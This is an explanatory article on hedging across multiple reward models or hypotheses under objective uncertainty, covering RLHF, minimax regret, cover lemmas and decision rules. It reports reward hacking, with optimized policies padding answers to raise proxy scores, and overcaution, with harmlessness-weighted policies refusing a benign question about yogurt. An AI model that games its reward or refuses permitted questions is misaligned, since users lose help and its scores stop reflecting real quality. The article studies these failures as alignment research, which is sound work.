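# Hedging across several reward hypotheses or policies when the true objective is uncertain

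## Why one learned reward model can be the wrong thing to trust

AI designers usually fit one numerical objective to human judgments and then train a system to optimize it. When they are unsure what objective the system should pursue, they can hedge across reward hypotheses by keeping several candidate objectives, or several trained systems, that reflect different things people might have wanted. They hope to lose less if their favourite candidate turns out to be wrong.

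The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing actions. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or response, with higher numbers for better ones. In a task with many steps, the return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, and a policy's value is its average return. A chatbot that answers a single prompt takes only one step, so its policy's value is the average reward of its responses.

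### From comparisons to a policy

Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for "a good answer", so developers learn one from people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt x and two responses and mark the one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score r(x, y) that predicts those marks. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, links scores to marks:

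P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If one response scores one point higher, the model predicts that the annotator picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time.

In the second stage the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well. They maximize the average score minus a penalty, λ · KL(π‖π_ref). The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the same model before reward training. Under the best policy for this objective, π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). The exponential can magnify the reward model's errors. With λ = 0.5, overrating a response by two points multiplies its weight by e⁴, or about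 55. Best-of-n sampling is an alternative that requires no further training of the language model. It draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

### Several reward functions fit the same data

Suppose that in every pair of answers the annotators compared, the more accurate answer was also the longer one, and they chose it. A reward function that scores accuracy and one that counts words would both predict every recorded choice. They would disagree only when a long, inaccurate answer is compared with a short, accurate one, and the data contain no such pair. A policy that optimizes the word count will pad its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses answer length as an illustration, and mentions actual cases of optimized policies writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

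Better data would settle that case, but other ambiguities remain no matter how much data is collected. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. This doesn't matter with a single reward model, since the same response still scores highest. But with five models, the lowest of the five scores means little because each model has its own arbitrary zero.

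In tasks with many steps, even adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a 2022 paper, proves this for tasks that can end early. For example, a robot in a maze might receive −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1. If annotators only compare stretches of equal length, both rewards predict the same choices. But the best policy with −1 per step is to leave by the shortest route, while with +1 it is never to leave.

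This problem is less worrying than it first appears, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). The paper tests whether any two reward functions that would have produced the same data also lead to the same result in use. Most kinds of data pass this test if the aim is only to find the best policy for the environment the data came from. The maze problem, for instance, goes away once annotators compare whole runs of different lengths. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) likewise states that, in RLHF, if annotators see everything that happened and choose with exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities, unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policy but not the reward function.

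Ambiguity alone is therefore not a reason to use several reward models. But the reassuring result depends on conditions, most of which don't hold in practice. One condition is that annotators' choices are noisy. If they chose the better option every time, their choices would reveal only an order, and knowing that someone ranks gold above silver above bronze does not tell a system whether to risk bronze for a chance at gold. Another condition is that the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards learned from demonstrations, a function that fits perfectly in training can take essentially any value wherever the new environment behaves differently. Demonstrations determine only the average reward over an action's possible results, so errors that cancel out under the old probabilities no longer do so under new ones. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability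 in Reward Learning* (2025) recounts such failures, which researchers encountered when they moved a learned reward to a new environment. The result also requires unlimited data, which no real data set provides.

### Retraining on the same data

Fitting the reward model several times shows what the data leave undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, five from each of five language models that they had pretrained with only the random seed changed. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. For the largest summarization models, accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their rankings disagreed more as reinforcement learning moved the policy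 away from its starting point.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, scored identical responses with ten reward models trained on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14. Arbitrary constants in each model's scores could explain that, but the ten models also differed in the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response, where such constants cancel. One weakness of the experiment is that all ten models share one frozen network and differ only in a final layer of 2,048 weights. Some of the spread may therefore come from each layer's random initialization, and the experiment can't detect errors in the shared network.

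Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use a toy problem to show how trusting one noisy reward estimate can lead to a bad policy. The problem has three responses, and the least valuable one has the least reliable score. Over 1,000 simulated sets of scores, a policy that took the scores at face value did worse than choosing uniformly at random 39% of the time. A policy that discounted unreliable scores did worse than random 0.15% of the time. The researchers chose the noise levels themselves, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how real reward models behave.

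A reward model can inherit biases from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, built reward models on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, using identical comparisons and training settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. In an earlier pair of reward models from another developer, the top answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" were variants of "Freedom" for Llama and of "Love" for Gemma. Around 100,000 comparisons were enough to narrow the gap between those two families, but not the gap between either of them and a third, Qwen. One-word answers are only a small part of behaviour, but the bias is lasting and doesn't come from the random seed, so a committee of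 reward models all built on the same base model would share it.

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide larger variation on specific kinds of judgment. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), five training runs of a reward model varied by only about 0.011 in overall benchmark score, but by 0.072 on the part that tests subtle preferences.

### Reward hacking

An error in a reward model does little harm until something optimizes against it. Reward hacking means raising the score of a learned or stated reward while the true objective stagnates or falls. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of this effect. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the proxy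 and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β depending on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They fitted this form on n up to 1,000 and it held when they went to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data improved the results. A KL penalty, in their setting, did no better than stopping early, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

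Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in the curve mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding. If the proxy were instead the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, harder selection would bring smaller gains than the proxy predicts, but never a decline. Averaging several reward models reduces independent noise but doesn't correct a false pattern that all of them have learned, which is a common-mode error. The gold model is also only a stand-in for the true objective, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between what annotators mark and what people really want.

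The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for overoptimization also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment at larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and asked how far one can safely optimize. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data, and data buy little: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by some 40% if one takes the formula at face value. Their proof covers any policy that learns from the M comparisons, however it uses them,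 so a committee that learns from the same comparisons sits under the same ceiling. In that model hedging cannot beat the best use of the data on average, and its benefit has to come from avoiding the fall. (The model treats the reward of each response as an independent draw, which rules out much of the generalization that real reward models manage.)

A recent case shows why it can help to consult a second reward model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies that put heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, but a second reward model that was not used in training scored them negatively.

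### An unknown objective, or many people who disagree

The term "preference uncertainty" is used for two different situations. In the first, there is one right objective that the designers do not know, and annotators' judgments are noisy evidence about it. In the second, people want different things, and knowing exactly what each person wants would still not settle what the system should do.

Standard reward learning treats the second situation as if it were the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no constraint on each response's score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Say 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but the fitted reward ranks B first, then A, then C, an order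 that no annotator holds. Collecting more comparisons would not change this order, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

Hedging across reward hypotheses mainly addresses the first situation, in which the objective exists but is unknown. Disagreement among people matters here when it changes the argument, for example when the members of a committee represent groups with a claim to be heard rather than guesses that may be false.

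### Three arrangements called a committee

For example, a policy asked a borderline medical question can give a full answer, refuse, or offer general guidance and a referral. Under one reward hypothesis, full information serves users best, while under another, caution comes first.

| Response | Value if information matters most | Value if caution matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 0 |
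| Refusal | 0 | 10 |
| General guidance | 6 | 6 |

One policy can be trained on several reward hypotheses at once. A policy trained against both columns would probably give general guidance and earn 6 whichever hypothesis is true. Its regret, the value lost compared with the best policy for the true reward, would be 4 in either case. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

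Alternatively, the designers can train one policy per hypothesis and choose between them using a person's judgment, a classifier, or evidence that arrives after training. The regret is then 0 if the choice is right and 10 if it is wrong. The reliability of the choice depends on whether it uses information that the original comparisons did not contain.

They can also choose one of the two policies at random, with equal probability. This earns 5 on average under either hypothesis, which is slightly worse than general guidance here but would be better if guidance were worth only 4. Formally, the random choice is itself a single randomized policy, but in practice its timing matters. Choosing anew for each question spreads the bad outcomes over many users, while choosing once before deployment has the same average but makes every answer depend on the same hypothesis.

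## The regret guarantee from a covering set of reward functions

The medical question had only two reward hypotheses, so a committee could include both. Comparison data are usually consistent with infinitely many reward functions, but a committee can include only some of them. A policy that does well under every reward function in the committee will also do well under those left out, if each of them is close enough to one in the committee. A short proof shows how close is enough.

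### Value and regret in symbols

Planning theory describes a task with many steps as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward t steps ahead to γᵗ times its size. The value of a policy π under r is its average discounted return:

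V(π, r) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …].

In a reward-uncertain MDP, the planner knows everything except which of the plausible reward functions is the true one. Write V*(r) for the highest value any policy achieves under r. Then

- Regret(π, r) = V*(r) − V(π, r),
- MaxRegret(π) = the largest Regret(π, r) over all plausible r,
- MinimaxRegret = the smallest MaxRegret(π) over all policies π.

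*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) explains what maximum regret means in practice. If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ on average, whichever plausible reward function is the true one.

Here is the medical question again, with general guidance (C) worth 7 instead of 6. There is only one step, so γ = 0.

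| Action | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Designers who commit to R1 choose A and risk a regret of 10. If they choose C, they risk a regret of only 3. No random mixture of the three actions has a lower worst-case regret than C. The values under the two reward functions add up to 10 for A, 10 for B and 14 for C, so for any mixture they add up to at most 14. The mixture's value under at least one function is therefore 7 or less, so its regret under that function is at least 3.

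### The cover lemma

Suppose two reward functions r and r′ never differ by more than ε, whatever the state and action. Then for every policy π,

|Regret(π, r) − Regret(π, r′)| ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

To prove this, we compare the two reward functions under the same policy. The rewards at step t differ by at most ε, which discounting reduces to γᵗε. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), summing over all steps shows that V(π, r) and V(π, r′) differ by at most ε/(1−γ).

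The best achievable values are just as close. Let π* be the best policy for r. Then

V*(r) = V(π*, r) ≤ V(π*, r′) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ V*(r′) + ε/(1−γ),

and the same holds with r and r′ exchanged. Regret is V* minus V. Each of these can move by ε/(1−γ), so regret can move by twice that.

Now take a committee that is an ε-cover, meaning that every plausible reward function lies within ε of some member. Let π be a policy whose regret is at most ρ under each member. For any plausible r there is a member r′ within ε of it, so

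Regret(π, r) ≤ Regret(π, r′) + 2ε/(1−γ) ≤ ρ + 2ε/(1−γ).

The policy's maximum regret on the whole plausible set is therefore at most ρ + 2ε/(1−γ). If the committee members are themselves plausible, a policy that minimizes maximum regret on the committee comes within 2ε/(1−γ) of the lowest maximum regret achievable on the whole set, because a policy's maximum regret on the whole set is never lower than on the committee.

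In the example, suppose the true value of each action may differ by up to half a point from its value under R1 or R2. The regret of C is then at most 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. It reaches 4 if the true value of A is 10.5 and that of C is 6.5, so the factor of 2 cannot be lowered.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the allowance grows in proportion to the highest possible value as tasks get longer. With ε = 0.1, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the allowance from 4 to 20 and the highest possible value from 20 to 100, so the allowance is a fifth of that value in both cases.

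Adding the same constant to every reward raises the value of all policies equally and leaves regret unchanged. We can therefore shift one reward function by a constant to align it with another before measuring the distance between them. For a chatbot, the constant can differ for each prompt. For regret, this solves the problem of arbitrary zeros that Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out. It doesn't help in the maze, where a constant per step adds more to long runs than to short ones.

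It is harder to ensure that r and r′ are close for every state and action, including those absent from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that retrained reward models can have similar accuracy on held-out comparisons without being this close.

Best-of-n sampling needs only a weaker condition because it makes no response more than n times as likely as the reference policy does. If r and r′ differ by 0.1 on average over the reference policy's responses, switching from r to r′ changes the value of any policy with this property by at most 0.1n. It changes the policy's regret, compared with the best policy that has the same property, by at most 0.2n. This limit grows with n and reaches 3.2 at n = 16.

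The guarantee also depends on realizability, the assumption that the true reward function is in the plausible set. The lemma holds for any reward function, so if the true one is outside the set, the allowance only grows, but nobody knows by how much. If every member overrates long answers by three points, the policy can lose up to three points more than ρ, and comparing the members won't reveal this because they agree.

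### How many members a cover needs

If a single unknown number between 0 and 1 determines the reward, ten evenly spaced members leave no plausible value more than 0.05 away. With the same spacing, two unknown numbers require a grid of 100 members, and d numbers require 10^d. Arranging the members differently would not help much. *Advanced Statistical Theory I* (Rinaldo and Choe, 2016) shows that the smallest set that comes within ε of every point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 has between (1/ε)^d and (3/ε)^d members, under any of the usual measures of distance.

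The size of the covering set therefore depends on how many numbers it takes to specify the reward. With no restrictions, there is one number for each pair of state and action. A problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 50, and the grid would need 10⁵⁰ members. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy, length and politeness, only the weights need to be specified. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that for linear rewards with d features learned from comparisons, the logarithm of the size of a closely related kind of cover grows at most in proportion to d·log(BR/ε), where B and R limit the sizes of the weights and features. The number of states doesn't appear in this bound.

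At the other extreme, one might assume only that the reward changes by at most L per unit change in its inputs. The logarithm of the cover size then grows like (L/ε)^p for p inputs, by Rinaldo and Choe's bound. With three inputs and L/ε = 10, the logarithm is 1,000, up to a constant factor.

Committees of learned reward models are far smaller than this. Banerjee and Gopalan's ten models differed in 2,048 weights, and even splitting each weight's range in half gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations, a number with 617 digits. The ten models are only a sample from the plausible set, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee for them.

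*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023) shows the trade-off in choosing ε when a learner receives feedback. One player must learn an unknown reward function over T rounds of a game. The proof replaces the possible reward functions with a cover of N(ε) members and bounds the total regret by εT + √(N(ε)·T). The first term is the error from using the cover, and the second is the regret from learning which action to take. A smaller ε reduces the first term but increases the second. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N(ε) = (1/ε)^d. After 10,000 rounds, the best choice of ε gives a bound of 0.2 per round for d = 2. For d = 10 the bound is 0.73, which is weak because regret cannot exceed 1 per round.

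A committee's guarantee also covers some reward functions that are not close to any member. If a policy's regret is at most ρ under every member, it is also at most ρ under any weighted average of the members, with no allowance added. This is because the best value a policy can achieve under the averaged reward is at most the weighted average of the best values achievable under each member. Under an equal average of R1 and R2, for example, A and B are each worth 5 and C is still worth 7, so C has no regret.

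The members therefore only need to surround the plausible set. If the true reward is some weighting of d known criteria, with weights that add up to 1, d members are enough, one for each criterion. Other sets have far more corners. If each of 50 numbers can vary independently between two limits, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

### What the hedge costs

Suppose the designers are 80% sure of R1. Action A is then worth 8 on average, and C is worth 7. Hedging with C gives up 1 in expected value and cuts the worst regret from 10 to 3. If the probability of R1 is between 30% and 70%, C also has the highest expected value.

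The expected value lost by choosing C over A rises with confidence. At 99%, A is worth 9.9 in expectation, but minimax regret still picks C, which is worth 2.9 less, because it ignores probabilities that other decision rules use. Whether the regret guarantee justifies the loss depends on where the 80% came from. A probability based on a long record deserves more weight than one from a reward model that was not trained on similar responses.

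The example is kind to hedging because C exists. Without it, the best the designers can do is toss a fair coin between A and B, which gives an expected value of 5 and an expected regret of 5 under either hypothesis. With n hypotheses, each of which gives 10 to its own action and 0 to all the others, the best guarantee is an expected regret of

10(1 − 1/n).

Choosing uniformly at random gives the lowest guaranteed regret, because the probabilities of the n actions sum to 1, so some action has a probability of at most 1/n, and its hypothesis may be the true one. The guaranteed regret is 5 for two hypotheses, 8 for five, 9 for ten and 9.9 for a hundred. Committing to one hypothesis risks a regret of 10, so with a hundred hypotheses hedging reduces the worst case by only 0.1. If some action were worth 7 under every hypothesis, choosing it would give a regret of 3 for any n. A large reduction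 therefore depends on having a good compromise action, which adding hypotheses doesn't create.

The coin's guarantee also holds only before the draw. Afterwards the system does A or B, and its regret is 0 or 10. When the choice is irreversible and happens once, such as which of two patients receives the only available organ, no later draws can offset a bad one. C loses 3 with certainty, which may be very different for the people affected even where the averages are similar.

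### Computing the policy

For a finite committee in a small environment, finding the best hedge is surprisingly easy. Let f(s, a) be the policy's occupancy measure, the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

V(π, r) = Σ f(s, a)·r(s, a).

Value is now a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives the factor in the lemma. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) uses the same fact in a method for exploring an environment before anyone has specified a reward. The system learns to predict occupancies for a family of policies, and can then produce a policy for whatever reward function a user supplies later, without further planning.

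An occupancy measure is valid if it satisfies a set of linear equations: the discounted visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. So for a committee r₁, …, r_N the planner first computes each V*(rᵢ), which is an ordinary planning problem, and then solves

minimize δ, subject to V*(rᵢ) − Σ f(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a) ≤ δ for every member i, with f valid.

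This is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The solution may be a randomized policy, which takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of f over all actions in s. Solving the program exactly requires listing every state, which is infeasible for a language model because every possible text is a state.

When the plausible set is infinite, Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which alternates between two steps:

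1. Find the policy with the lowest maximum regret on a short list of reward functions. Its regret on the list is a lower bound on the true minimax regret.
2. Search the entire plausible set for the reward function under which that policy's regret is largest. If this regret is no higher than the lower bound, stop. Otherwise add the reward function to the list and return to step 1.

The example starts with R1 alone. Step 1 returns A, with regret 0. Step 2 finds R2, under which A has regret 10, and adds it. Step 1 now returns C, with regret 3. Step 2 finds no reward function under which C has higher regret, so C is the answer. The method builds its set as it runs, each time adding the reward function under which the current policy has the most regret. In the experiments, a fairly small set was enough.

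Step 2 takes the most computation because it has to choose a reward function and a rival policy together. Regan and Boutilier wrote it as a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, and found that solving it exactly was feasible only for small problems. Dropping the requirement that these variables be whole numbers made it much faster. The resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%, but the procedure is no longer guaranteed to reach the right answer.

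Planners usually save time by working backwards one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier note that this does not work for minimax regret, because it would allow the worst-case reward function to change at each step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) prove in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that a backward method is exact when the uncertainties are independent. Uncertainties about human preferences seldom are, since someone who cares about privacy in one state probably cares about it in the next.

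Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing the minimax-regret policy with unknown rewards is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is consistent with the linear program being fast for a given committee, because a committee that adequately represents the plausible set may have exponentially many members.

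Even a short list of candidates is hard to handle if they differ in how the environment works. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* by translating 3-SAT into a planning problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause on a list. Each clause becomes a candidate environment, and the policy's action in each state sets one variable. A policy with zero regret in every environment exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. All the candidates reward the same goal and differ only in where actions lead, so a single policy has a different occupancy measure in each, and the linear program no longer applies. This difficulty does not arise with a set of reward hypotheses for one known environment.

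Lutz and colleagues also built an exact solver for policies that don't randomize. Given five minutes on a laptop, it found a policy and proved it optimal in 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for the earlier exact method. It solved two problems with 501 states but not a 64-state grid, where a 20% gap remained between its best policy and the proven lower bound.

The machine-maintenance problem is the closest to reward uncertainty, since its 18 candidates differ only in labour and material costs. In all three sizes of the problem, the optimal policy for one of the candidates had the lowest maximum regret possible without randomizing (555, 203 and 59.9), though a randomized policy might have done better. Planning for the average of the candidates gave a maximum regret of 580, 220 and 63.3. Hedging here meant committing to one candidate's optimal policy, and choosing well required testing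 each policy against all 18 candidates.

#### Policies that are best for some plausible reward

Many reward functions share the same best policy, so we can search over policies instead of reward functions. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one plausible reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2010) observe in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that the rival policy in step 2 can always be nondominated. Given a list of nondominated policies, we can solve a small linear program for each one instead of the mixed-integer program. On random test problems, the whole computation took about a tenth of the time.

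The list has to exist before the guarantee can apply. For environments with 64 states, the table compares the average number of nondominated policies that Regan and Boutilier found to the size of a grid with ten values per reward dimension.

| Reward dimensions | Reward functions in the grid | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 5 seconds |
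| 6 | 1 million | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 100 million | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Both counts grow very quickly with the number of dimensions, though there are far fewer policies than grid points. The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, the average count rose from about 3 to 11 as the number of states went from 4 to 64.

An incomplete list of policies is often good enough. If the list includes a policy within η of the best for every plausible reward function, the hedge computed from it has a maximum regret at most 2η above the minimum, much as in the cover lemma. With 256 states and six reward dimensions, the first 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours, and each regret computation after that took under half a second. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh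 and Kim, 2012) sped up the search by orders of magnitude. The algorithm divides the space of reward functions into regions, each with its own optimal policy, and steps from each region to its neighbours. It must still visit every region, so its running time grows with the number of policies.

### Asking instead of hedging

Besides hedging, designers can ask people for more information, and minimax regret helps them decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the remaining range, so either answer halves the range. Because people find it hard to put a number on an outcome, the question can instead be a choice between having the outcome for certain and a lottery between a better and a worse one.

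Their strategy chooses which reward to ask about by multiplying the width of each reward's open range by how often the current hedge, or the rival policy that does most to raise its regret, takes the rewarded action in the relevant state. Choosing by width alone can waste questions on rewards that neither policy collects, and uncertainty about those rewards has no effect on the regret between the two policies.

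They tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards, using a simulated user who knew the true rewards. The hedge was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions. After fewer than 100, on average, maximum regret had fallen to zero, so the policy was provably optimal. At that point, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about rewards remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. Asking about the widest range left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

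Regan and Boutilier's other test was a small model of a data centre that divides three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changes. The model has 90 states and 10 actions. Regret was close to zero after about 200 questions, which concerned 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. They also compared the regret-based procedure with maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Questions based on the maximin policy covered 68% of the pairs and reduced regret more slowly. In the random problems, the regret-based procedure soon overtook maximin even on worst-case value, because its questions were more informative.

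These results suggest that a designer may be able to leave much of their uncertainty about people's preferences unresolved. But the simulated user answered every question correctly, and the true rewards always lay within the initial ranges. A single wrong answer could exclude the true reward function from the plausible set, and a maximum regret of zero would then no longer guarantee that the policy is optimal. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

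Each answer also makes the next computation easier. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier discard and add nondominated policies as the questioning proceeds, because the full set is generally too large to keep.

### The least favorable prior

Minimax regret takes no probabilities as input, but its solution corresponds to a particular set of them. If each member i of the committee has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then a policy's weighted average regret can't exceed its largest regret. So for any choice of weights, the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve is a lower bound on minimax regret.

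The highest such lower bound comes from the weights that statisticians call the least favorable prior. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) gives a test for it, stated for statistical error instead of regret. In terms of regret, if a policy is the best one for some weights, and its largest regret equals its average regret under them, then the policy is minimax and those weights are least favorable. MIT's lecture slides *Minimax Procedures* present the same idea as a game against Nature, who picks the weights knowing that the statistician will respond as well as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest lower bound equals the minimax regret if both sides have finitely many options and may randomize.

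In the example, let p be the weight on R1. The average regret is 10(1 − p) for A, 10p for B and 3 for C. Any p from 30% to 70% gives a lower bound of 3, which C attains. At p = 80%, A has an average regret of 2, so the bound is only 2. Without C, the least favorable prior is 50–50 and the bound is 5. For n mutually exclusive hypotheses, the least favorable prior has equal weights, which again gives 10(1 − 1/n).

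V*(rᵢ) doesn't depend on the policy, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average reward. The minimax-regret policy is therefore also optimal for a single reward function, Σ wᵢrᵢ, and solving the linear program for the committee yields these weights as a by-product. Standard training on this averaged reward works when C is available but can fail otherwise. If C is unavailable, A, B and the fair coin all earn 5 under the averaged reward, and an optimizer that settles on A has a maximum regret of 10, compared with 5 for the fair coin.

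The weights also depend on which actions are available and on the units in which each hypothesis measures reward. If we remove C and double every value under R2, so that B is worth 20 there, the minimax-regret policy chooses B two thirds of the time, even though the evidence for R2 hasn't changed. Its expected regret is 6.67 under either hypothesis, and the least favorable weights are two thirds on R1 and one third on R2. When the data determine only how each hypothesis ranks the outcomes, the designers choose its scale, and they can shift the hedge toward R2 by scaling up its values.

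## Decision rules for a committee that disagrees

Minimax regret is one way to choose a policy when reward hypotheses disagree. Other rules can lead to a different choice, even with two hypotheses and two actions.

| Action | Value under R1 | Value under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

### Five rules

Write Vᵢ(π) for the value of policy π under hypothesis i. As before, wᵢ is the weight of that hypothesis.

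The most familiar rule maximizes the weighted average, Σ wᵢVᵢ(π). If the weights are the probabilities that the hypotheses are true, this average is the policy's expected value. With equal weights, A is worth 50 and B is worth 1.5, so the rule picks A. Averaging uses all the designers' beliefs about which hypothesis is likelier and how much is at stake. The argument often made for averages, that good and bad luck even out over many decisions, is weak here because the same hypothesis is true every time. If R1 is true, choosing A is a mistake every time. Averaging also gives a system no special reason to serve all the hypotheses. In the discussion of the online essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, one participant notes that equal weights on making paperclips and making staples create no pressure to make both.

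Maximin picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. B is worth at least 1 and A may be worth 0, so it picks B. The rule needs no weights and guarantees a minimum value. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1939 to minimize the largest expected loss when no probabilities are available. Wald later described the problem as a game against Nature. He conceded that Nature doesn't try to maximize anyone's loss, but since its choice is unknown, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

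Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's work in 1951, pointed out that "loss" could mean either negative income or the shortfall from the best result possible in the circumstances. Minimizing the largest negative income is the same as maximin. Savage saw no serious justification for it and warned that it could make evidence useless. This happens in the example if a test identifies the true hypothesis 99% of the time. A policy that chooses A when the test points to R2, and B otherwise, earns an average of 0.99 under R1 and 99.02 under R2. Choosing B every time is still the maximin policy, because it earns at least 1 under either hypothesis.

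Minimax regret measures how far each policy falls short of the best one under each hypothesis, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. A's largest shortfall is 1, under R1, and B's is 98, under R2, so the rule picks A. A hypothesis under which every policy scores badly doesn't dominate the decision, because regret measures only how much better another policy would have scored.

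Between the average and maximin lies the average over the worst tail, or conditional value at risk (CVaR). The designers choose a fraction α, and the rule maximizes the average value over the lowest-scoring hypotheses that together carry a weight of α:

CVaR_α(π) = max over c of [c − (1/α) · Σ wᵢ · max(c − Vᵢ(π), 0)].

The best c is the value at the edge of the tail. The policy's score is the weighted average when α = 1, and the rule becomes maximin when α is no larger than the smallest weight. With ten equally weighted members and α = 0.2, the score is the mean of the policy's two lowest values, so one member's extremely low value gets half the weight instead of all of it, as it would under maximin. In the example with equal weights, the rule picks B for α up to about 0.505 and A above that.

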